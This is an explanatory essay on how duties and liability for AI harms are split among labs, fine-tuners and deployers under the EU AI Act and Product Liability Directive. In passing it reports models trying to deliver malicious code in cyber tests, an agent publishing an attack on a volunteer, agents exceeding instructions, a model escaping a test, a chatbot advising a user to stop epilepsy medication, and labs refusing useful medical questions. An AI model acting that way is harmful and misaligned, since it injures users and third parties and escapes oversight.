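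| Average-data | Scores on public benchmarks, or results for similar models | They may have little to do with ranking job applicants |
| Spend-based | The assumption that an expensive model from a famous lab is safe | Price is hardly evidence at all |

A lab usually publishes its results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes the model's abilities, tests and known problems. Even a good system card with hundreds of pages may contain nothing about employment gaps, because the lab had no particular reason to look into them.

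Averages are even less reliable for models than for paper. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber challenges, Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the model. An average across these models would not have described any of them well.

Nothing in the table's first column is equivalent to the buyer's own tests, which are more like measuring emissions with a meter on the chimney. The software company can run the paired-application test on its tool regardless of what the lab has disclosed.

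How much this can reveal depends on how often a fault occurs. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of answers, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A company needs about 60 tests to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 20, about 3,000 for one in 1,000, and 3 million for one in a million, and somebody has to check the answers. A supplier that serves millions of people may come across a one-in-a-million fault within a day. Ordinary tests won't reveal a fault that depends on a trigger phrase the company never thinks to type, however many it runs. A small company can therefore manage without the supplier's data on common faults in its own product, but it depends on what the supplier tells it about rare or hidden ones.

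### What the labs publish

AI companies have recently told the public less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly study from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how openly they describe their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which makes it harder for a fine-tuner to work out where a bias came from.

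Some of the fall may come from the way Stanford measured it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. New entrants don't explain the whole fall, because Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although the criteria changed between those two scores. The index came out in December 2025, eight months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers, so it doesn't show whether enforcement has made labs more open.

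A high score would not mean that a model is safe, because the index measures whether a company discloses information. A company that disclosed very bad test results could still score well.

### Why a clean result can expire

Safety results can't be added up along a supply chain the way emissions can, because later training can change the behaviour that the lab tested. When a carmaker presses steel into doors, the steelmaker's figure of 2 tonnes of emissions remains correct, and the carmaker adds its own emissions to it.

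After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless data, it gave harmful responses more than 50 times as often as before. A fine-tuner that kept quoting the lab's original rate would have been badly wrong, even if the lab had measured it perfectly, and nothing in the lab's document would have looked out of date.

Some of the lab's information is still useful after fine-tuning. Its descriptions of the training data and of the tests it ran remain accurate. A warning about a weakness also keeps much of its value, because the fine-tuner knows where to look even if its own training has made the weakness better or worse. A clean test result is the most likely to mislead, because it describes the model before fine-tuning, which the customer will never use.

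The fine-tuner therefore needs the tests more than the scores. If the lab publishes only that its model passed 98 per cent of a private bias test, the recruitment-software company can't check whether its own version still does. If the lab shares the questions and marking scheme, the company can repeat the test after every round of training. Labs have a fair reason to keep some questions private, since anyone who has them can train a model to pass, but they could run those tests on the customer's version themselves.

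Fine-tuning, a new system prompt, an additional tool or an update to a hosted model can make a test result out of date. Each result should therefore come with the model version, instructions, tools and date, and the company should treat it as out of date when the version, instructions or tools change.

### What a buyer can demand by law

The AI Act already requires a model provider to give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties (Article 53(1)(b)). Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its licence and acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

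Annex XII doesn't list safety-test results, so a lab could fill in every heading and still give the recruitment-software company no figures on bias. In that case, the lab might struggle to show that the company could understand the model's limitations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a template for this documentation. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers the template a natural starting point but expects makers of high-risk systems to need more, because the template covers all general-purpose models, whatever their use.

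Article 25(4) of the AI Act would provide more, but it applies to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027. The maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026).

Article 25(2) deals with a different case, in which one company takes over as provider by changing another company's system or its purpose. Suppose the retailer turns a general chatbot into a tool for shortlisting applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then do three things in particular:

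- supply technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system complies;
- inform the retailer about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing.

The Omnibus added this list to Article 25(2) but not to Article 25(4). The law is therefore more explicit about what the retailer gets when it repurposes a chatbot than about what the recruitment-software company gets when it builds on a lab's model as intended. The software company would be wise to try to get the same three items written into its contract with the lab.

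The chatbot's provider owes the retailer none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores the restriction still takes on a provider's duties, but has no right to help from the chatbot's provider. This is fair to a firm that sells a chatbot for recipes and doesn't know how to assess a hiring tool. But the exemption requires only one sentence in the terms of service, so cautious lawyers will probably include it even for products that their own sales staff are offering to HR departments.

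Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) does not let suppliers opt out by ruling out high-risk use. Schnurr would add this opt-out, except for suppliers that market their product for high-risk use or have knowingly accepted such use. Article 25(2) would be better with the same exception.

Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt from Article 25(4), but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. It's hard to see how this would work when a company may download a model without ever contacting the lab, let alone signing an agreement. Schnurr thinks the duty should arise only where the two have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, in which case the lab would owe the downloader nothing under Article 25(4). If the model also falls below the systemic-risk threshold and the lab meets the conditions for the open-source exemption, the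 lab has no duty to provide the Annex XII documentation either. The downloader would then have to rely on its own tests and whatever the lab chose to publish.

Suppliers can also refuse some requests. On Schnurr's reading, a request must be necessary to meet a specific duty under the Act and not go beyond the current state of the art. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the buyer can ask. The recruitment-software company could reasonably ask which groups of people the lab's bias tests covered, but a demand for the entire training set would probably fail.

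Trade secrets also limit what a company can demand from its supplier. Article 25(5) protects them where a provider has to cooperate under Article 25(2), and Schnurr points to a recital that gives similar protection to suppliers of components. He suggests choosing the channel according to how sensitive the information is. A lab could publish the model's purpose, share test procedures under a confidentiality agreement, and show details of security weaknesses only to a regulator or a trusted third party. (Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for disclosure to a regulator or third party, because suppliers owe the duty to the maker of the system.) But secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding a known bias, because the lab can warn that its model ranks applicants with employment gaps 2 places lower without revealing how it trained the model.

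Under the Omnibus, authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaking these rules in Article 25(2) and (4), according to the final text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The new wording covers "providers and operators". A lab is a provider, but a firm that only sells data may be neither, so it's uncertain whether authorities could fine it.

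Article 25(4) also requires both sides to have a written agreement, so a small software company that asks a large lab for one and gets no answer could itself be in breach. The company should keep a record of its request, because an authority setting a fine has to consider each company's degree of responsibility.

Official help has been slow. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 25 and allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms, free of charge. The Omnibus sets no date for either, and in June 2026 Schnurr was still recommending what they should contain. He reports that companies are already asking their suppliers to clarify the high-risk duties.

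### Direct requests or a chain

Many companies that make high-risk systems have no contract with the lab whose model they use. They may build on a general assistant from one company, which runs on a model from another. Schnurr compares a direct design for getting information to them, in which every supplier deals with the maker of the high-risk system, with a chain, in which each company asks only its own suppliers and passes the answers on.

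Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the maker and its suppliers, which suggests the direct design. But that design soon requires many agreements. Suppose 200 firms build high-risk tools on the same assistant, which uses five models from five labs. If each firm signs with the assistant's provider and all five labs, they need 1,200 agreements. In a chain, the firms sign only with the assistant's provider, which signs with the five labs, for a total of 205. A direct design also requires each firm to know which models the assistant uses. Direct agreements are even harder to arrange when an agent calls a search engine or another web service while it works, since the service's owner may never learn that the service is part of a high-risk tool.

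Schnurr prefers the chain for these reasons. It follows contracts that companies already have, and each company needs to know only its neighbours.

The assistant's provider may not pass information on, either because it makes the provider's own product look bad or because the provider does not realise that a technical note from a lab matters for hiring. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address what companies further up the chain owe one another. If the law also limited the duty to direct contracts, as he proposes, the labs would owe the 200 firms nothing under Article 25(4), and any information the firms got from them would depend on what the assistant's provider had negotiated. That limit would reduce the duties of the labs and of Microsoft, which sells such assistants and was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to.

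Suppliers can pass routine documents down the chain, since a delay of a few weeks does little harm. Urgent warnings need a faster route. A lab that discovers a dangerous fault could publish a notice naming the affected versions. Even firms the lab has never heard of could then check whether they are affected, provided they know which model they are using. The assistant's provider should therefore at least have to disclose which model the assistant uses.

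### Who must report a change or an incident?

Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unasked from information that a buyer requests. News of changes and incidents mostly has to come unasked, because a buyer can't ask about an update it doesn't know about. The Act covers some of these reports and leaves others to contracts, even after the high-risk rules apply.

| What happens | Who usually knows first | Who needs to know | Basis for telling them |
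|---|---|---|---|
| The lab updates a hosted model | Lab | Recruitment-software company | The lab must keep its documentation up to date; a prompt alert depends on the Article 25(4) agreement |
| Another firm's tool on the same model causes serious harm | That firm, then perhaps the lab | Recruitment-software company | The Article 25(4) agreement, if it covers incidents |
| The retailer has reason to think the rankings endanger applicants' rights | Retailer | Recruitment-software company and the authority | Article 26 |
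| The software company traces a fault to the lab's model | Recruitment-software company | Lab and its other customers | Mainly contract |

The last row shows a gap that matters to everyone else who uses the model. Under Article 73, the software company must report a serious incident to the authority and investigate it, but Schnurr points out that the article doesn't require companies in the chain to help one another investigate. If the company only adds a filter to its own product, other firms could keep selling tools with the same fault. He recommends that the lab also be told about problems in one product so that it can warn the makers of others.

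If the model runs on the lab's servers, investigators may need logs that only the lab holds. A court might order the lab to hand them over once somebody has sued, but a company that wants to stop the harm in the first week needs a contract that already gives it access. It could ask for notice before each update, temporary access to the old version for comparison, a named person to call, and logs of its own use on request. Large customers can probably get most of this, but small ones usually have to accept standard terms.

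Schnurr also suggests a shared incident database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. It could reach companies that have no contract with one another, which neither the direct design nor the chain does well. Existing AI incident databases depend largely on reports from users, who can describe a strange ranking but seldom know which model produced it. A shared database would be much more useful if companies had to add the model and version to each report.

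## Who pays after harm has occurred?

A company can meet every duty in the AI Act and still owe an injured person money. The Act imposes fines for breaches but gives victims no right to damages. Victims can seek damages under product liability law for injuries from defective products, and under contract, negligence, equality or data protection law for most other losses.

The EU is about to replace its product liability rules, which date from 1985. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The first published version gave 9 December, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.)

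Compliance with the AI Act still matters as evidence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume a defect. Compliance with the rule does not create a presumption that the product is free of defects, and it is a complete defence only if complying caused the defect.

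Because the Omnibus delays the requirements for listed high-risk uses until December 2027, an injured person cannot use a breach of them to trigger the presumption before then. For a tool already on sale by that date, this route to the presumption may be unavailable for years.

### Which products and losses count

The Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge. India's consumer law, by contrast, excludes free services, which may leave out harm from free AI apps, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). The paper also finds that the law's three roles of manufacturer, seller and service provider fit the AI value chain badly. A fine-tuner, for instance, might be a seller, a service provider or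 both.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the developer, is liable for the software's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a lab gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services, but a court could well consider that release commercial.

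People can claim under the Directive for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless they used it for work at all. Financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. The rejected job applicant in the earlier example would therefore have to use equality law. The matplotlib volunteer whom an agent attacked in an article could claim only if the attack had made him ill. Hugging Face could not claim, because only natural persons can.

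Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand has to compensate people the agent injures, but it does not have to compensate people for savings the agent loses. This exclusion of lost money is the one most likely to matter for agents that buy and sell. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### One injured user and three companies

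Suppose a lab supplies a general-purpose model from its own servers. An app company fine-tunes it and sells a wellbeing chatbot, which a gym chain offers free to its members. A member with epilepsy tells the chatbot she is tired. It replies that her tablets are the cause and that she can safely stop taking them. She does, and has a seizure, breaks her wrist and develops an anxiety disorder, which her doctor diagnoses. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to €40,000. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar failure, in which a tuned model gives suicidal advice because its further training left out psychological warning signs.

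Her first difficulty is that the Directive does not treat information as a product, and the chatbot gave her only words. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had followed a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

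Her argument seems stronger than the one the app company would make, that its chatbot is no different from a newspaper. The software produced this advice itself, whereas a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote. The company's choices of training data, filters and tests also affected what the chatbot told someone with epilepsy. According to the Directive's recitals, people can expect software makers to design their algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. No court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

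**The app company** is the easiest to sue. As the manufacturer of the finished product, it is liable for its own mistakes and for defects in the components it built in. It cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the gym or another third party contributed. A notice that the chatbot "does not give medical advice" might not protect it either, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the company can foresee that people who use a wellbeing app will ask it about their tablets.

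**The lab** is liable as the maker of a component if its model was defective and made the app defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so a hosted model should qualify. If the lab is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

The lab has a defence if the app's design, or the app company's instructions, caused the defect. Hacker and Holweg suggest testing the original model under standard conditions. If it does not misbehave, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the company that customised it. They would generally excuse the lab for risks that arise only from a particular use, unless the lab failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limits.

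Checking whether the model was safe before fine-tuning is a sensible starting point, but a model could pass that test and still have been unsafe to build on, because even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safeguards. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which for many models includes fine-tuning. A claimant could argue that a safeguard ordinary customers remove by accident is itself a defect.

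A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if software within its control caused the defect. Software counts as within its control if the manufacturer can supply updates or authorised the modification. A lab that fine-tunes its model for customers on its own servers will therefore struggle to use the defence. A lab that published the weights has a better chance, although an open licence, read literally, authorises people to modify the model.

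**The gym chain** only distributed the app. Under the Directive, she can sue the chain only if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the chain fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. If the chain had put its own logo on the app, it would be liable as a manufacturer. She might also have a claim under national negligence or contract law, for example if the gym's staff had recommended the app for managing epilepsy.

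If the app company and the lab are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured user can recover the full €40,000 from either, but no more than that in total. This protects her if the app company is bankrupt, because the lab then has to pay everything. Whichever company pays can seek reimbursement from the other, and national law determines how much it gets back. Her own carelessness could reduce her damages, so the companies would probably ask why she didn't call her doctor.

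### When a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

The app company is a manufacturer because it makes an app. The Directive also treats a company that only fine-tunes a model for others to use as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market.

Courts first have to look for a definition of "substantial" in product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

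- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The definition does not mention computing power. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the Directive, and vice versa. Companies would then have to answer one question instead of two. This could work with their own test, which considers risk as well as compute. It would work badly with the European Commission's one-third rule, because making a model broadly malicious with 6,000 examples would not count as a substantial modification. For compensation, a test based on hazards makes more sense than one based on compute.

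A company that modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not affect. A garage that fits new brakes can prove that a faulty airbag is unrelated to its work. A fine-tuner will find this much harder, since training a model on one subject can change its answers on others.

### Proving what went wrong inside a model

The injured member does not have the training data, the test results or the app company's logs. Once she has shown the court that her claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order a company to compile new documents and to present technical evidence in a form she can understand.

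The duty applies only to defendants, so if the claimant sues the app company alone, national law determines whether she can get anything from the lab. This gives her a reason to sue the lab too, even if the app company could easily pay the whole €40,000.

Several presumptions make her task easier:

- The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes, if the product breaks a relevant safety rule, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
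- It must presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical for that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume it.

The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she does not need to explain how the model works to benefit from a presumption. Her chat history might be enough to show a likely defect. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, the app company could rerun her conversation many times and try to show that something other than the chatbot's design produced the answer.

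A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Showing that the company itself didn't know is not enough. Nor would it be enough to show that few people foresaw emergent misalignment, because asking the model some open-ended questions could have revealed it. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a lab that still runs a model on its servers in 2028 may have to meet the standard of what researchers know in 2028.

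### Which countries are ready

EU countries have to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, the injured member would have to rely on the existing national rules, because a court cannot usually apply a directive directly against a private company. The court would interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as it could.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's count, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law less than four months before the deadline. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, then among the twelve, has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 8 October, according to Hausding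 (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the law as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989 and expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies damages.

Countries generally may not make the Directive's rules stricter or more lenient, but national laws will still differ. Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which might make it easier to trigger the presumptions, but Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this. Damages for pain and suffering will still depend on national law.

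If the app company launched its chatbot in 2025, the old rules still apply. But under the new Directive, a substantial modification through an update or continued learning counts as putting a new product on the market, so replacing the underlying model could bring the chatbot under the new rules.

### What the withdrawn directive left to national law

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims, including some for losses that product liability excludes. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did.

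Without it, national law determines how a rejected job applicant, or someone whose AI agent lost their savings, has to prove a claim. Some national laws already help claimants. EU equality law, for instance, shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination. But someone with an ordinary negligence claim may have to show exactly what a company did wrong and how that caused the loss, with no special right to see the logs.

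Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposal. In an October debate reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

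Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. A better argument against a new law is that the revised product rules already cover the worst injuries and national courts can handle the rest. The courts probably can when the victim knows which company to blame and has the evidence, but both are unlikely when the failure involves a chain of three companies, most of which the victim has never heard of.

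The Directive has a clearer gap for harm caused during testing. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate about harm before commercial release. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A lab whose unreleased model escapes from a test would probably have this defence, even if the model injured someone. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

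### How courts have treated each company

The four best-known court cases come from North America and concern different kinds of law. Only one has ended in a decision on who was liable.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* concerned a deployer, an airline whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer did not need to know who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but its reasoning would apply to many claims against businesses that use AI to deal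 with customers.

Workday, the defendant in *Mobley v Workday*, is in a similar position to the recruitment-software company. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so that anti-discrimination law could apply to it directly. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

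*Garcia v Character Technologies* is the closest case to the wellbeing chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with characters on the company's app. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which she alleged had supplied technology for the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or what share Google should bear.

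The judge distinguished design from ideas, much as a European court would have to distinguish software from information. In Garcia's case, design included choices such as how the app checked users' ages. The wellbeing chatbot's advice to stop taking tablets is harder to classify, because the harmful words resulted from the design.

According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. In early December, these were still only allegations. If California wins, labs could be held responsible for failures that happen before any customer is involved, which the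 EU's product rules probably do not cover.

Companies in such cases often argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI did. Blycha and colleagues reply that negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. After so many published incidents, they argue, a company that deploys an agent should know that the agent may exceed its instructions. This argument is convincing for an agent with access to a live database, but less so for the gym chain, which had little reason to suspect that its members' chatbot would discuss epilepsy drugs.

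### How contracts move the bill

A contract between companies cannot reduce what they owe an injured person under the Directive, but it can change who bears the cost afterwards. Four kinds of term do most of this:

- An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, such as damages and legal fees.
- A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.
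- A usage policy forbids certain uses. A customer that breaks it may lose access to the model and may have to indemnify the supplier.
- An insurance clause requires a company to hold a policy that could pay a claim.

Suppose the lab and the app company are both liable for the €40,000, and a national court would assign 60 per cent of it to the lab and 40 per cent to the app company. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

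| Contract terms | Whom the member sues | App company bears | Lab bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on liability | Either | €16,000 | €24,000 |
| App company can recover at most €6,000 from the lab | App company | €34,000 | €6,000 |
| The same cap | Lab | €16,000 | €24,000 |
| App company indemnifies the lab in full | Either | €40,000 | €0 |
| The same indemnity, but the app company has only €10,000 | Lab | €10,000 | €30,000 |

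The member gets €40,000 in every row. With a cap, the final split can depend on which company she sues, even though that choice has nothing to do with who caused her injury. A lab's lawyers will therefore ask for an indemnity as well.

The last row shows the limit of a lab's bargaining power. A lab can get a small company to indemnify it, but if the company can't pay the full amount, the lab bears the rest because the member can sue it directly. The lab therefore has a reason to check whether its customers are insured, or at least those that sell to people who are ill.

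Insurance spreads the cost over many companies and can reward care if insurers charge less for well-tested products. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury, and how those policies treat contractual promises to indemnify others. Without that check, an app company could find that its policy covers the member's claim but not its promise to indemnify the lab.

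Insurers also need to estimate how often claims will arise, which is difficult when a model may change several times a year. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage the use of agents if deployers have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. This would help victims find someone to sue, but insurers would still need to know how often the agent fails.

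### The party that could have prevented it, or the weaker one?

Whether an indemnity makes the right company pay depends on what went wrong. If the app company removed a medical filter to make its chatbot friendlier, it should pay, and an indemnity in the lab's favour ensures that it does. If the lab's original model already generated advice to stop taking prescribed tablets, the same indemnity shifts the cost from the lab, which could have retrained the model, to the app company, which could only have filtered the model's answers or bought a different model.

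A standard contract uses the same wording for both failures. The app company will probably sign it anyway, because the other large labs are likely to want similar terms. The company with less bargaining power then pays for the harm, even if the other company was better able to prevent it. The lab also bears a smaller share of the loss, so it has less reason to fix the fault.

Usage policies can have the same effect. A rule that customers must keep a filter switched on assigns a precaution to the company that can take it. A blanket ban on "medical use" may do little except give the lab grounds to claim an indemnity, particularly if its sales staff knew that the customer was building a wellbeing app. Neither policy binds the injured member, who never agreed to it.

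The Directive has one rule that takes account of company size. A manufacturer that builds a small or very small company's software into its product can agree not to seek recourse from that company. The European Parliament and Council wanted to help small software firms innovate. The rule can help a five-person firm that sells a speech component to a carmaker, but not a small app company that buys its model from a lab worth hundreds of billions, because that company is the customer rather than the supplier.

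The two companies could instead agree by contract that each pays for harm caused by the faults it introduced. The lab would pay for harm that its original model also produces in an agreed test, and the app company would pay for harm that appears only after its own changes. They would have to keep the original model and the test results, and decide in advance how to split the cost of harm that neither company's work would have caused alone. Reed Smith already recommends that contracts clearly assign responsibility for safety updates and give each side access to the information it may need to defend against a claim. A small app company that cannot get a large lab to agree to all this could at least ask that the liability cap not apply to personal injury caused by faults in the original model.

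## Should the main duties lie with model providers or further down the chain?

Almost everyone in this debate would divide the duties among companies, but people have disagreed about where the main ones should go since lawmakers first discussed the AI Act. Some would start with model providers, because a few of them supply everyone else. Others would start with deployers, because harm depends on how a model is used. Duties could also be assigned by making each company responsible for whatever it can change, or by giving each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

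### One repair for every customer

The case for placing the main duties on the model provider is clearest when every customer inherits the same fault. Suppose a model sometimes repeats private details from its training data, and 500 companies have built products on it. If each company has to add its own filter and 95 per cent do so properly, 25 products still leak. If the provider retrains the model, the leak stops in every product that moves to the new version. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives this kind of leak as an example of a risk that providers can handle more reliably than their customers.

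Labs also have the training data and most of the expertise. Supervising a handful of labs takes fewer experts than supervising thousands of deployers, which matters because governments struggle to hire experts. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn a basic salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at the evaluation organisation METR.

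California and New York have recently passed laws that impose safety duties on large AI developers. Targeting developers by size avoids the need to decide which models or uses are dangerous, but as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the laws may not cover a very capable agent from a small company.

The main objection to placing the main duties on model providers is that they can't foresee everything that happens after release. Anthropic had a Claude agent run a vending machine in its own offices, where an improved version did much better than the first. The improved version did worse at the Wall Street Journal. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that it gave away a games console, bought live fish and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Users could easily talk it into bad decisions, and the test in Anthropic's offices had not shown how it would cope at the newspaper.

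A lab held responsible for every use of its model may also become too cautious. After the wellbeing chatbot's bad advice about epilepsy tablets, a lab could protect itself by training its model to refuse all questions about medicines, but that would also break a hospital pharmacist's tool built on the same model. The lab would be liable for harmful answers but lose little by refusing useful ones, so it would have an incentive to refuse too often.

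### Rules for the use

Wang and colleagues make the most developed case for regulating applications and their consequences. The same model can write stories that are unsuitable for children, draft legal documents that expose a client's secrets, and produce computer code with security holes. A rule for the model itself has to ignore the differences between these risks, so lawmakers base it on something all the uses share, such as the computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

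Companies can also avoid a technical rule by changing their methods. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes, and got the commercial traits they wanted outside the rules. Wang and colleagues note that these crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. A compute threshold has a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. It can also burden a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computing power.

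Wang and colleagues add that the law rarely holds makers of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them. Telephone makers, for instance, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. This comparison helps model providers less than it seems to, because a telephone only carries the caller's words, whereas a model composes the harmful answer itself.

One of the paper's four authors works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft would benefit from lighter duties on models. But the paper argues that labs should share responsibility for harm further down the chain, because they are few and powerful and keep control of core parts of the system.

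Putting the main duties on users is a serious problem when users can't carry them out. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American software suppliers, some of which left customers to manage risks they had little practical control over. A retailer can test its ranking tool for common biases, but it could do little about a rare fault hidden in the lab's model except stop using the tool.

Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, on three conditions. Regulating how the model is used must be impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the rule must do more good than harm.

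A model that could help someone make a biological weapon probably meets these conditions, because punishing the user would come too late and the danger comes from what the model can do. A hiring tool that ranks parents lower fails the first condition, since equality law already applies to the employer and a test on paired applications can find the bias. Sorting risks this way is more useful than asking whether labs or users are "responsible" in general. Labs would have strong duties for a fairly short list of dangers, though somebody would still have to make them disclose the more ordinary faults they know about.

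### The lobbying over the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2022, national governments in the Council began discussing whether to add some. Google and Microsoft argued that the burden should fall on companies that put the technology to high-risk uses. OpenAI argued similarly, in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023.

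The Council did not fully accept this. Its December 2022 position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide how in later legislation. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and general-purpose systems had become better known.

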